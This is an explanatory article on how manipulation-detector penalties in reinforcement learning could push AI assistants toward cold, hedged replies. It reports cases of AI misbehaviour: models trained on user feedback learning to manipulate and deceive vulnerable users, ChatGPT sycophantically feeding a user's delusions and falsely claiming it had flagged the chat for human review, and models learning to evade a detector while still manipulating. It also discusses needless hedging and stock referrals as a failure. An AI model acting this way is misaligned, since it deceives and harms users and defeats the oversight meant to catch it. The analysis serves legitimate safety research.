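# How training penalties from manipulation detectors can make AI assistants colder

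## Manipulation detectors and why they flag sincere warmth

A manipulation detector is software that classifies an AI assistant's replies as manipulative or harmless. Developers of assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can run one on finished conversations to measure how often a model manipulates people. They can also use it in training to penalize replies it flags, so that the model learns to manipulate less. But manipulators imitate the language of people who care. If the detector flags that language, training may teach the assistant to avoid it, which would probably hurt users in distress the most. No published experiment appears to have trained a model against a manipulation detector and then measured how cold its replies became. The concern therefore rests on combining separate findings, starting with what the detectors do and how often they are wrong.

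Suppose a man writes to an assistant at night that his wife has left, he has not slept for three days, and he has nobody to talk to. Two possible replies both begin, "I'm so sorry. I'm worried about you. Please don't wait until next week." The first continues, "Call your doctor in the morning." The second continues, "Upgrade tonight, because I'm the only one who has been here for you." The first reply is sincere, its urgency fits his situation, and he can check the advice against what he knows of his own state. The second uses his loneliness to get money out of him. A reader can tell them apart by looking at what each reply urges the man to do, since the warm wording gives almost no help.

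### Manipulation, warmth and coldness

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) sets out the definition of manipulation that Google DeepMind uses. It starts from persuasion, which is any influence that aims to change what a person believes or does. Rational persuasion openly offers facts, reasons and evidence and leaves the person free to weigh them. Manipulation deliberately bypasses the person's reasoning by exploiting mental shortcuts and biases or by misrepresenting information. Deception is one form of manipulation. The definition excludes coercion, which takes options away, and nudging, which changes how options are presented. DeepMind's announcement, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), puts the distinction more plainly by contrasting a model that supplies facts for a healthcare decision with a model that uses fear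 to push someone into a bad decision.

Under this definition, emotional language alone does not make a reply manipulative. Telling a man with chest pain that he may be having a heart attack will frighten him, but it also gives him a true and relevant reason to call an ambulance. Influence is manipulative if it fails to respect the person's reasoning, which a detector can only estimate from text.

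Warmth is the degree to which replies lead users to infer good intent, friendliness and care. Coldness is a loss of warmth where the user needs it, and shows up as detachment, hedging or stock referrals to a professional. Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of the truth. It often comes with warm wording, but the two are distinct, since an assistant can correct a user kindly or flatter one in flat prose.

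### How a flag enters training

A pretrained language model only continues text. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, mainly in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example replies. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own replies, and the training algorithm adjusts it toward those that earn more reward. The reward often comes from a reward model, a separate model trained on human preferences to score replies.

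When the detector flags a reply as manipulative, the training code subtracts a penalty from the reply's reward. The size of this penalty is fixed and is called the penalty weight. The training code cannot recognise false positives, which are flags on replies that are not manipulative. If the detector flags both replies to the sleepless man, the advice to see a doctor loses as much reward as the sales pitch.

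### What the detectors read

The simplest detectors are trained classifiers. A developer collects labeled replies, converts each one into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents its content), and trains a small model to predict the label from those numbers. In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) trained one such classifier for each of ten categories of "hidden intentions", their term for covert agendas in a reply that steer what a user believes or does. Each classifier receives only one question and its answer, without the earlier conversation.

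Emotional manipulation is one of the ten categories. Its description lists fear appeals, urgency, guilt, artificial bonding and "empathy-based grooming", and the sample phrase for grooming is "I worry about you". The reply that sends the man to his doctor contains nearly those words and an urgent request. Srivastav and colleagues add that the goal of the tactic is to bypass rational scrutiny, so the reply would not meet their full definition, but a detector that has learned only the surface features of the definition would still flag it.

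Judging models, the more flexible option, are general-purpose language models that receive the conversation along with written instructions and return a verdict, usually with reasons. The instructions can describe one tactic, list many, or ask in general terms whether the reply manipulates. Developers also decide how much of the conversation to supply. Srivastav and colleagues gave their judges a single question and answer, as they had with the classifiers. In *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark of manipulation over several turns, OpenAI's GPT-4o plays the human user and a version of the same model judges the replies of 13 other models, so any quirk in how GPT-4o identifies manipulation affects all 13 results. The screening tool in *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) alternately checks the user's message and the assistant's reply for signs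 of a parasocial relationship, a one-sided emotional bond, and gives the judge all the preceding dialogue each time.

How a judge rates a warm reply depends a good deal on how much context it receives. "Please don't wait" looks like manufactured pressure if the judge never receives the earlier message in which the user described chest pain. But a kind sentence that looks harmless alone looks much less so after three weeks in which the assistant has discouraged the user from seeing his friends.

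Classifiers of emotional engagement look for something broader than manipulation. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, describes 25 such classifiers, each a prompt that asks a language model about one emotional cue. Five check the whole conversation for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and possible dependence on the model. If a relevant one fires, narrower classifiers run with earlier messages as context: twelve judge a user message, six judge an assistant message, and two judge a message and its reply together. The cues on the assistant's side include pet names, mirroring the user and asking personal questions, even one a good doctor would ask, such as "How have you been sleeping?"

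Phang and colleagues built these classifiers to describe how people use ChatGPT. They checked each one against a small set of internal examples, and they offer the output as descriptive statistics, without claiming high precision for any single interaction. They also mark a whole conversation as positive if any one message triggers a classifier, which they note biases long conversations toward false positives. If a classifier wrongly fires on 1% of messages, independently each time, a conversation of 100 messages has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. These limits matter little for a chart of average use, but they would matter if a developer deducted reward each time one of these classifiers fired.

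### What the flags catch correctly

Manipulation detectors can work well on the right material. In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner, came to believe through talking to ChatGPT that he had found a mathematical formula of limitless potential and that the fate of the world depended on him. *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the conversation ran to more than a million words over 300 hours. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, obtained the transcripts from Brooks and reported in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025) that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages.

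Adler ran some of the open-source classifiers from the OpenAI and MIT project over a sample of 200 messages. They marked more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages as showing "unwavering agreement", TechCrunch reported in *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*. Futurism reported that more than 90% affirmed the user's uniqueness. Adler told Nolan that OpenAI had classifiers able to detect the over-validation, but that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". OpenAI replied that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how the product responds to people in distress. In the transcripts, ChatGPT also assured Brooks that it had flagged the conversation for human review, but OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT had no ability to do this.

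The flags were right in this case, but for reasons that do not apply to every use. The classifiers looked for unwavering agreement and for praise of the user as special, which are close to sycophancy and different from kindness. The high rate of flags also mattered, because 170 agreeing messages in a sample of 200 are much stronger evidence than one. A monitor that adds up flags over a conversation can therefore tolerate many errors on individual messages. The simplest training penalty applies to each reply separately, so it lacks that tolerance. The flag rate from one disastrous conversation also cannot give a false-positive rate, which has to be measured on conversations in which nothing went wrong.

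Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, describes the same pattern in its reporting on delusional spirals. A user presents a grandiose or paranoid idea, and the model affirms it with endless attention, empathy and reassurance, but none of the pushback that a friend or therapist would give. The danger comes from the missing pushback. A detector that looks for empathy will find as much of it in a good conversation with somebody whose mother has died as in a delusional spiral.

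Spotting manipulative wording is also different from preventing harm. Akbulut and colleagues measured both the wording and the harm in nine studies with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India, on questions of public policy, finance and health. Participants rated their belief about a topic on a scale from 0 to 100. Some then discussed it with Google's Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges, while a control group turned over information cards that favoured one side. In one version, the model was told to use specific manipulative tactics to pursue a hidden goal. In another, it had the hidden goal but was not told to manipulate, and it was forbidden to invent misinformation or deceive the participant. Afterwards, participants rated their belief again and faced tasks with real stakes, including one that involved money.

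The model could shift beliefs and behaviour. King reports that it used the most manipulative tactics when told to and was least effective on health topics, and she cautions that laboratory behaviour does not necessarily predict real-world behaviour. For anyone designing a penalty, the important result is that how often the model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict whether it changed people's minds. King adds that some tactics may be more likely than others to lead to harm, but this needs further research.

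A developer who trains the cues away cannot assume that harmful influence will fall in proportion. Akbulut and colleagues would still count the cues, because they regard an attempt to subvert somebody's reasoning as a harm in itself, whether or not it works. This is a fair argument for penalising failed manipulation, but not for penalising the same cues in a reply that makes no attempt to subvert the user's reasoning.

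### How often detectors flag harmless replies

A search found no false-positive rates from 2025 or 2026 for sincere empathy, validation of a user's feelings or justified urgency. However, *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025), a paper on detecting manipulation in conversations between people, warns that such systems may misclassify harmless talk and stigmatise healthy disagreement.

Srivastav and colleagues come closest to measuring this. They set up two small open models to produce manipulative replies on cue and ordinary replies otherwise, with 400 prompts per category, split about evenly. For emotional manipulation, the cue was a vulnerable user with a problem involving food or work, and the manipulative reply made that user feel guilty. They then asked a range of models to judge the replies. In one condition, the instructions described the category. In another, generic instructions asked only whether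 the reply contained hidden intentions of any sort. The table gives results for seven of the judges. Its last column is for a different category, strategic vagueness, which covers evasive hedging.

| Judge | Harmless replies flagged in the emotional manipulation set, category described | The same, generic instructions | Vague replies missed, generic instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 9% | 7% | 100% |
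| Mistral Medium 3 | 8% | 10% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 12% | 96% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8% | 13% | over 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12% | 65% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11% | 91% | 12% |
| Gemma3-12B | 11% | over 99% | 1% |

When the instructions describe the category, the judges wrongly flag between 8% and 12% of harmless replies. Under generic instructions, the rate ranges from 7% to nearly 100%, and it differs more than tenfold between o3 and Claude Opus 4, two leading models from the same period. The newer GPT-5.4 raised fewer false alarms than GPT-4.1 under generic instructions, averaged across the ten categories, but it missed more of the real cases and raised slightly more false alarms on emotional manipulation.

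Srivastav and colleagues do not split these figures by how warm the harmless replies were, so the figures are not error rates for empathetic replies. Some of that steady 8% to 12% may also be mislabeled replies that deserved the flag. When three annotators checked 40 of the emotional manipulation examples, their majority verdict matched the label in 90% of cases.

In the condition that describes emotional manipulation, the instructions tell the judge to consider whether the reply is emotionally supportive, and they list empathy, validation and encouragement as points in its favour. A judge with those instructions would probably pass the sincere reply to the sleepless man, and it might wrongly fail a curt, factual one. The generic instructions are more likely to count against warm replies. They tell the judge to look for inappropriate emotional appeals and for subtle attempts to influence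 the user's thinking or behaviour, and almost any advice to see a doctor is an attempt to influence behaviour. The wording of a prompt, which a developer may write in an afternoon, can therefore determine whether a detector wrongly flags warm replies or cold ones.

There is direct evidence that style alone can cause a trained classifier to flag text. Srivastav and colleagues' classifiers were highly accurate on new examples from the topics in their training data. On harmless replies from another topic, they were less accurate and often flagged text that merely shared vocabulary or style with manipulative text. They also missed real manipulation on unfamiliar topics. For several categories, the F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of real cases caught and has a maximum of 1, dropped below 0.15. Such a classifier has learned how manipulation sounds in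 its training set. If the manipulative examples there sound caring, as they often will for emotional manipulation, it has learned to associate caring language with manipulation.

Better labels would help, but someone has to decide what a harmless reply looks like. In the laboratory, the same model produces a manipulative version and a clean one, so researchers know which is which. Srivastav and colleagues point out that real use provides no clean version for comparison, and that the line between helpful persuasion and covert manipulation depends on the user and the conversation history.

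### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a fairly accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when manipulation is rare. The share of flags that are correct, the precision, follows from Bayes' rule:

precision = (catch rate × prevalence) / (catch rate × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

Most of a detector's flags can be wrong when prevalence, the share of all replies that are manipulative, is low. As an illustration, suppose 1% of 10,000 replies are manipulative, and a detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It catches 90 of the 100 manipulative replies but also flags 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so only about 15% of its 585 flags are right.

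The measured rates give a lower precision. GPT-4.1, when given a description of the category, caught 84% of emotional manipulation and wrongly flagged 10% of harmless replies. If 1% of replies are manipulative, about 8% of its flags would be correct. For half of all flags to be correct at that prevalence, a detector that catches 90% of cases would need a false-positive rate of about 0.9%, well below any in the table.

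Nobody knows the true prevalence of manipulation, and it changes during training. If a model manipulates in one reply out of ten, the illustrative detector has a precision of 67%, which a developer might well accept. If the penalty works and manipulation falls to one reply in a hundred, precision falls to 15%, and at one in a thousand it is below 2%. Precision falls even though the detector hasn't changed, because there is less manipulation to catch while the detector still flags non-manipulative replies at the same rate.

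The 495 false flags may not be spread evenly across the harmless replies. Suppose a fifth of those replies (1,980) are warm, and the detector flags 20% of the warm ones and 1.25% of the rest.

| Replies | Number | Share flagged | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | 100 | 90% | 90 |
| Harmless and warm | 1,980 | 20% | 396 |
| Harmless, other | 7,920 | 1.25% | 99 |

The overall false-positive rate is still 5% and the precision is still 15%, so a developer who checks only those two figures will notice no change. But 80% of the false flags are now on warm replies, and the detector is sixteen times as likely to flag a harmless reply if the reply is warm.

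### Errors tied to a style

A human auditor who reads flagged conversations loses a few minutes to each false positive, whatever kind of reply was flagged. Training is different because the model changes in response to the flags.

If the 495 errors fall at random, every harmless reply has the same 5% chance of a penalty, whatever its style. The errors add noise to the reward and may slow learning, but they average out over many replies and favour no style. If the errors instead fall mostly on warm replies, a model that drops the warm wording cuts its chance of a penalty on a harmless reply from 20% to 1.25%. The model can learn to do this as it learns anything else that reliably changes the reward, and more data makes the pattern clearer.

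The detector flags 90% of manipulative replies and 20% of warm ones, so the average penalty is still highest for manipulative replies. But warm replies are far more common. Replacing the model's 100 manipulative replies with average harmless ones would remove about 85 flags, while rewriting its 1,980 warm replies in a neutral style would remove about 371, even if the model kept manipulating. How strongly the penalty pushes a model toward either change depends on the rest of the reward, including any reward the reward model gives for kindness.

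A detector could in principle flag coldness too. Srivastav and colleagues count evasive hedging as a form of manipulation, along with safetyism, their category for needless refusals and moralising. But several of their judges rarely flagged the hedging. Under generic instructions, o3 and Mistral Medium 3 missed every vague reply, and GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 missed at least 96% of them. GPT-5.4 still missed 97% when given the definitions of all ten categories at once. The vague replies in that test concerned artificial intelligence and exercise, so the figures may not hold for a user in distress. If they do, these judges would almost never flag a model that replaces "I'm worried about you" with a paragraph of careful qualifications.

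## How a penalty shifts the model's replies

What a model learns from a penalty depends on how the penalty compares with the rest of the reward. Even if a judge overlooks hedging, the model won't necessarily learn to hedge, because its replies must still score well on everything else. Developers have good reason to want such a penalty. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models by reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable, the models learned to target them and behaved properly with the others.

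### From flags to training

The general form of the penalty is a subtraction:

training reward = reward-model score − λ × number of flags

Here λ is the penalty weight. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas et al., 2026) used this form with λ = 0.5 to curb unwanted behaviours in counselling replies and short stories. A judge compares each reply with a list of these behaviours, and each one it finds counts as one flag.

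The formula also works for a manipulation detector, which might apply one test to a reply or ten. A reply flagged by a single test loses λ, but with ten tests, "I'm worried about you, please don't wait" could count as a fear appeal, as pressure and as artificial bonding, and lose 3λ. Baldo and colleagues guard against this by discarding any new penalty that overlaps with one already on the list.

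GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common algorithm for reinforcement learning, turns these rewards into changes in the model by comparing replies to the same message. The model writes several replies, with some randomness so that they differ. The reward model scores each one, the detector checks each one, and the training code works out the rewards. The code then subtracts the group's average from each reward to get the reply's advantage:

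advantage = reward of this reply − average reward of all replies in the group

Finally, the code adjusts the model's parameters so that the words of each reply become slightly more likely in answer to that message if the reply's advantage was positive, and slightly less likely if it was negative. The further the advantage is from zero, the larger the change. The model then answers a new batch of messages, and the cycle repeats for hundreds or thousands of steps.

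Each training step is designed to be small. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO to study how a judge's instructions can make a model sycophantic. Its version of GRPO removes the incentive to move a probability more than 20% from its value when the model wrote the replies.

Penalties affect the advantages only when they differ between replies in the same group. If the detector flags every reply to a message once, each reply loses λ, the average also falls by λ, and the advantages don't change. A judge that flags nearly everything, as Gemma3-12B did under generic instructions, would therefore be useless as a monitor but would have little effect on the model's style.

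### Four replies to a distressed user

Suppose the model writes four replies to the sleepless man whose wife has left. The scores are invented for illustration.

| Reply | Example | Reward-model score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm and accurate | "I'm so sorry. I'm worried about you. Please call your doctor in the morning." | 1.0 | +0.225 |
| Warm and sycophantic | "I'm so sorry. You did nothing wrong, and she'll regret this." | 0.9 | +0.125 |
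| Neutral | "Three nights without sleep needs medical attention. Call your doctor in the morning." | 0.7 | −0.075 |
| Detached and hedged | "Separation affects people differently. You may wish to consider speaking to a professional." | 0.5 | −0.275 |

The average score is 0.775, so training without a penalty makes both warm replies more likely, including the one that flatters him. A high score for flattery is realistic. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) took factual questions in which the user leaned toward a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that made a correction, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

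Now suppose the developer sets λ to 0.5 and the detector flags both warm replies. The last column shows what would happen if the detector flagged only the sycophantic one.

| Reply | Reward, both warm replies flagged | Advantage, both warm replies flagged | Advantage, only the sycophantic reply flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm and accurate | 0.5 | −0.025 | +0.35 |
| Warm and sycophantic | 0.4 | −0.125 | −0.25 |
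| Neutral | 0.7 | +0.175 | +0.05 |
| Detached and hedged | 0.5 | −0.025 | −0.15 |

With both warm replies flagged, the neutral reply scores highest and is the only one that training makes more likely. The detached reply began half a point behind the warm, accurate one and now ties with it. The detached reply's advantage rises only because the penalty lowers the group's average, as its own score is unchanged.

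If the detector flags only the sycophantic reply, the same λ makes the warm, accurate reply more likely than before, because the penalty makes its closest alternative less likely. In this example, the model becomes colder only because the detector also flags the warm, accurate reply by mistake.

Some versions of GRPO also divide each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of how widely they spread. Bhattacharjee and colleagues do this, while Baldo and colleagues do not. The penalty brings the four rewards closer together, cutting their standard deviation from about 0.19 to 0.11. After division, the neutral reply's advantage is 1.61 with the penalty, while the warm, accurate reply's was 1.17 without it. Training would then push toward neutrality harder than it had pushed toward warmth.

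### When neutral replies earn more

The example assumes that the detector always flags warm replies and never flags neutral ones. Real detectors flag some of each, so the comparison has to use averages. Write s for the average score of a kind of reply and f for the share of such replies that the detector flags:

expected reward of a warm reply = s(warm) − λ × f(warm)

expected reward of a neutral reply = s(neutral) − λ × f(neutral)

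Neutral replies earn more when the second line exceeds the first. Rearranging the terms gives the break-even condition:

λ × (f(warm) − f(neutral)) > s(warm) − s(neutral)

The left side is the average extra penalty on warm replies, and the right side is their lead in score. Suppose the lead is 0.3 and the detector flags 20% of warm replies and 2% of neutral ones. The flag rates differ by 0.18, so λ must exceed 0.3 / 0.18, or about 1.67, for neutral replies to score higher on average. With λ = 0.5, warm replies lose 0.10 on average and neutral ones lose 0.01, so warm replies still lead by 0.21. At that weight, the flag rates would have to differ by more than 60 percentage points to reverse the order.

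A biased detector therefore does not guarantee a cold model, but the condition is easier to meet when the reward model scores warm replies only slightly higher than neutral ones. If the lead is 0.05, λ needs to exceed only 0.28. Multiple flags also lower the λ required. If warm replies draw 0.9 flags on average and neutral ones draw 0.1, a λ of 0.375 cancels a lead of 0.3.

A developer will often have to choose λ without good estimates of these flag rates. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tests an interface that warns users about manipulative tactics, and it describes a reliable classifier that uses only conversation text as an open problem.

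It is easier to measure how much the scores vary, and Papadatos and Freedman (2024) used this in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* to set λ for a penalty on sycophancy. They generated 32 comments on each of a set of poems and chose λ so that the penalty typically varied three quarters as much as the reward. Applied to the four replies above, with both warm ones flagged, their rule gives a λ of about 0.29. The warm, accurate reply would keep first place, by 0.71 to 0.70. That margin is far too small to rely on, but it shows how much the ranking depends on λ, which a developer might otherwise choose by intuition.

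### What the model already tends to write

The break-even condition identifies the reply that earns more reward, but not how often the trained model will write it. Shapira and colleagues analyse an idealised kind of training in which the model seeks reward but pays a cost for moving away from its starting behaviour. A number β sets how strongly the reward counts against that cost. The trained model's probability for each reply is then proportional to

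starting probability × e^(β × training reward)

A flag multiplies this quantity by e^(−βλ). With β = 5 and λ = 0.5, a flagged reply keeps only about a twelfth of the weight it would have had. Applied to the four replies, with an invented starting mix, the formula gives these shares (rounded):

| Reply | Starting share | After training, no penalty | After training, both warm replies flagged | After training, only the sycophantic reply flagged |
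|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm and accurate | 50% | 74% | 40% | 89% |
| Warm and sycophantic | 20% | 18% | 10% | 2% |
| Neutral | 20% | 7% | 43% | 8% |
| Detached and hedged | 10% | 1% | 8% | 1% |

When the detector flags both warm replies, the warm, accurate reply and the detached one earn the same reward of 0.5. The model still writes the warm, accurate one five times as often because it was five times as likely at the start. Two developers could therefore use the same detector and the same λ and get different results. For example, a model whose earlier training taught it to give many stock referrals would be more likely to respond to the penalty with cold replies.

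The penalty also makes the model somewhat less warm well before the break-even point. With the flag rates of 20% and 2% and a λ of 0.5, the trained model would write the warm, accurate reply about seven times as often as the neutral one, compared with eleven times as often without the penalty. Users might find this loss of warmth hard to notice.

Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making a flagged behaviour more common than it was at the start:

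λ* = (1/β) × ln(m₁ / m₀)

In this formula, m₁ is the average of e^(β × score) over the flagged replies the starting model would write, and m₀ is the same average over the unflagged ones. If the formula gives a negative result, no penalty is needed. The formula was derived for agreement with false beliefs, and the penalty is applied only to messages in which the user holds one.

The same algebra applies to a detector that flags warmth by mistake. In the example, λ* is about 0.32, and at that weight the two warm replies together keep their starting share of 70%. With a smaller λ, training still makes the model warmer, though less than it would without a penalty. With a larger λ, training makes the model colder, and at 0.5 the warm replies' share falls to 49%.

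Shapira and colleagues tested the prediction behind their penalty by picking the highest-scoring reply from a growing number of candidates, but they did not train a model with the penalty. As the number of candidates grew, sycophancy increased where agreeing replies scored higher on average and decreased where correcting replies did. They warn that any practical detector will be noisy, partly because neutrality is hard to distinguish from soft endorsement.

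### Losing a phrase or losing warmth

The model receives one number for a whole reply, with no explanation of which words triggered the flag. Training links words to the flag by comparison across replies, since some words appear more often in flagged replies than in unflagged ones.

Suppose the group contains a fifth reply: "I'm so sorry. Three nights without sleep sounds awful. Please call your doctor in the morning." It scores 0.95 and leaves out "I'm worried about you". If the detector was reacting to that phrase and doesn't flag this reply, the reply has an advantage of +0.34, compared with +0.09 for the neutral one. Training then teaches the model to drop that one sentence but stay kind. Something similar happened in Baldo and colleagues' counselling experiment, where a penalty that specified the opening word "Okay" limited its spread.

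This outcome is only possible if the model sometimes writes the fifth reply, since training cannot reinforce a reply that never appears. The detector must also be reacting to the phrase and not to the caring tone. If it flags the fifth reply too, that reply's reward drops to 0.45 and the neutral reply has the highest reward again. A classifier that has learned how manipulation sounds may well do this, and the model could then avoid the penalty only by dropping the caring tone.

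The model's other way to avoid the flag is to hedge. In the four-reply example, hedging is a poor choice because the neutral reply also avoids the flag and scores higher. But the neutral reply still tells the man to call his doctor in the morning, and a detector that treats urgency as pressure will sometimes flag that too. If it flags the neutral reply half the time and never flags the hedged one, the neutral reply's expected reward at λ = 0.5 is 0.45, below the hedged reply's 0.5. The reward model preferred the neutral reply by 0.2, so at this λ the hedged reply scores higher whenever the flag rates differ by more than 40 percentage points.

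A hedged reply contains almost nothing that a manipulation detector would flag, because it expresses no concern and doesn't press the user to act. The model can also use it to answer almost any message, whereas to use urgency well it has to work out whether this user needs it now. The same paragraph about options and professional support could be sent to someone facing a bereavement, a debt or chest pain, though it would be a poor reply to each. If the reward model also scores caution highly, hedging gains a further advantage.

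*Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) describes a similar gap in penalties for sycophancy. A model can learn to resist a user's insistence and still ignore the evidence it was given, so the paper gives each failure its own term in the reward. A manipulation penalty likewise covers only one way of failing a user. It doesn't reward helpfulness, so that incentive has to come from the reward model's score. Training against a detector can also teach a model to avoid being flagged while still manipulating users.

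### A penalty designed to make replies neutral

So far neutrality has been a side effect, but some researchers want it. Jiao, Murali and Afroogh (2026), in *AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users*, propose what they call a sycophancy penalty for assistants that talk to children and teenagers. It is graded, so its size depends on how closely the reply matches the user's emotion:

training reward = helpfulness score − λ × max(0, similarity − τ)

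A sentiment model pretrained on 124 million tweets converts the message and the reply into lists of numbers. Their similarity is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. A reply with a similarity below the threshold τ is not penalized. Jiao and colleagues suggest λ = 0.1 and τ = 0.3, so a reply with a similarity of 0.7 receives a penalty of 0.1 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.04. The largest possible penalty, at a similarity of 1, is only 0.07.

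A penalty of 0.04 is negligible compared with the differences between the four replies' scores. If the warm reply has a similarity of 0.7 and the neutral one falls below the threshold, λ would have to exceed 0.75 to overturn the warm reply's lead of 0.3. But if a reward model's scores were much closer together, a penalty of 0.04 could change which reply scores higher. Papadatos and Freedman tied λ to the spread of the scores, but Jiao and colleagues do not.

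The penalty for a flag is the same whether a reply contains one caring phrase or five. The graded penalty instead shrinks with each small move away from the user's emotion, then stops at the threshold. Jiao and colleagues chose this design so that the model would settle at neutrality and hostile replies would not reduce the penalty further.

Emotional similarity is a poor measure of sycophancy. If the sleepless man writes in despair, "I'm so sorry, that sounds unbearable" probably matches his emotion and is penalized. "Cheer up, you'll meet someone new!" probably doesn't match it and so isn't penalized, though most people would find it colder. The penalty doesn't depend on whether either reply endorses anything false.

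Sentiment models can also be crude. Papadatos and Freedman tried a different model from the same family, and it rated "It's good, however it has flaws" as slightly more positive than "It's good".

Their own detector, a small classifier that reads the reward model's internal activity, shows how easily honest feedback can be defined as neutral feedback. When they trained it only on questions of opinion, it penalised any agreement, so they added examples in which the user was right and agreement was fine. For comments on poems, however, their non-sycophantic examples were simply neutral feedback. In their main test, they selected the best of up to 32 comments on each of 300 poems. The penalty worked as intended, making the chosen comments depend less on whether the user liked the poem. They did not train a model against the detector or measure whether the comments became less kind.

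### The argument for emotional neutrality

Jiao and colleagues start with the people who label the training data. Suppose an anxious teenager writes that everyone at school hates her. One reply validates her distress and doesn't question her belief, while another asks what evidence she has. They argue that adult annotators will prefer the first because it seems kind and the annotators never find out how she is doing six months later. The reward model then learns to score replies higher when they match the user's emotion.

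Jiao and colleagues consider this harmless for adults, because adults have already learned to manage their feelings. Teenagers are still learning by coping with manageable stress, and an assistant that soothes every worry takes away that practice. They draw on research on "desirable difficulties", the idea that people retain more from practice that takes effort.

One objection is that anxious users need validation before they will accept help, and may leave a cold assistant too soon. Jiao and colleagues reply that calming someone down does not make them more resilient. Another objection is that validation is standard practice in a crisis because it prevents escalation. They agree that it reduces distress in the moment but deny that this is a good measure of a young person's development.

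Much of this is reasonable, and an assistant that confirms a teenager's worst beliefs about herself harms her. But the argument concludes from this that the assistant shouldn't match her feelings either, which doesn't follow. A reply can begin with "That sounds really lonely" and then ask what happened at lunch. Jiao and colleagues also propose written principles for an AI judge, which would reward the question and penalise only replies that treat a distorted belief as fact. Their similarity penalty would probably count against the reply's opening sentence. The principles address the real problem, and it isn't clear what the penalty adds.

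The evidence they cite does little to close the gap. The one result they plot comes from a study of 666 people in which heavier AI use went with lower critical-thinking scores (a correlation of −0.68). That study concerns people who hand their thinking to a machine, not the effects of empathy, and a correlation cannot establish whether the heavier AI use or the weaker critical thinking came first.

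The claim about annotators also looks too strong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared the replies that people preferred with the ones they rejected in three datasets. The preferred reply was more agreeable more often than it was less agreeable, by a margin of 10.6 percentage points in one dataset, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third, but ties were the most common result in all three. The preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. People sometimes reward validation they shouldn't, but this depends a good deal on who is asked and how. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, which collects votes from users of a public website, and −2.3 in Community Alignment, which samples annotators across five countries.

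Bhattacharjee and colleagues also ran an experiment that bears directly on whether less empathy means less sycophancy. They picked 20 values, such as empathy and supportiveness, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic replies. For each value, they used GRPO to train two copies of the small model Llama 3.2 3B, one with a judge told to prioritise the value and one with a judge told to prioritise its opposite. They measured how often each model endorsed, or failed to challenge, a claim that needed correcting.

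The models trained to favour the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases on average, compared with 36.9% for those trained toward the opposites and 37.9% for a model trained with a value-neutral judge. Training toward 19 of the 20 opposites brought the rate below that of the neutral-judge model. The exception was the opposite of empathy, which led to less inappropriate agreement than training for empathy but no less than training with the neutral judge.

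One exception among 20 runs of a small model could be chance, and the test users were not teenagers in distress. Still, this is the closest thing to a test of the neutrality argument, and it doesn't support the argument. The largest effect, a gap of six percentage points, came from supportiveness. The instructions for that judge told it to reward replies that "validate their views" and penalise replies that challenged the user's position, which is close to explicitly asking for sycophancy. The instructions for empathy told the judge to reward replies that validated the user's feelings.

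Jiao and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty. They describe their values for λ and τ as a "theoretical baseline" and propose a series of tests, starting with expert ratings of 500 pairs of replies and ending with adolescent participants. They warn that a model tuned for neutrality could miss acute distress and respond insensitively to trauma or self-harm, so they call for a strict override in a crisis.

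The override would be needed often, because the proposal also includes a classifier that estimates how upset the user is and switches the assistant into its neutral mode above a certain level. Jiao and colleagues would set that level low, accepting some unnecessary switches to avoid missing cases, and the cues they list include repeated requests for reassurance and expressions of hopelessness. A teenager in the sleepless man's state would therefore get the neutral assistant unless the override detected the crisis first.

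## What colder replies look like and how users have reacted to them

A cold reply can be polite and accurate, so it is easiest to recognise when compared with a warmer reply to the same message. The table lists five signs of coldness, with invented examples.

| Sign | Situation | Warmer reply | Colder reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimers before any statement | A tenant asks if his landlord can keep the deposit because the carpet is worn | "That's frustrating. In most places he can't charge you for ordinary wear." | "I'm not a lawyer, laws vary, and this is general information only. In most places he can't charge you for ordinary wear." |
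| No acknowledgement | A woman asks how to cancel her late mother's phone contract | "I'm sorry about your mother. The provider will probably want a copy of the death certificate." | "The provider will probably want a copy of the death certificate." |
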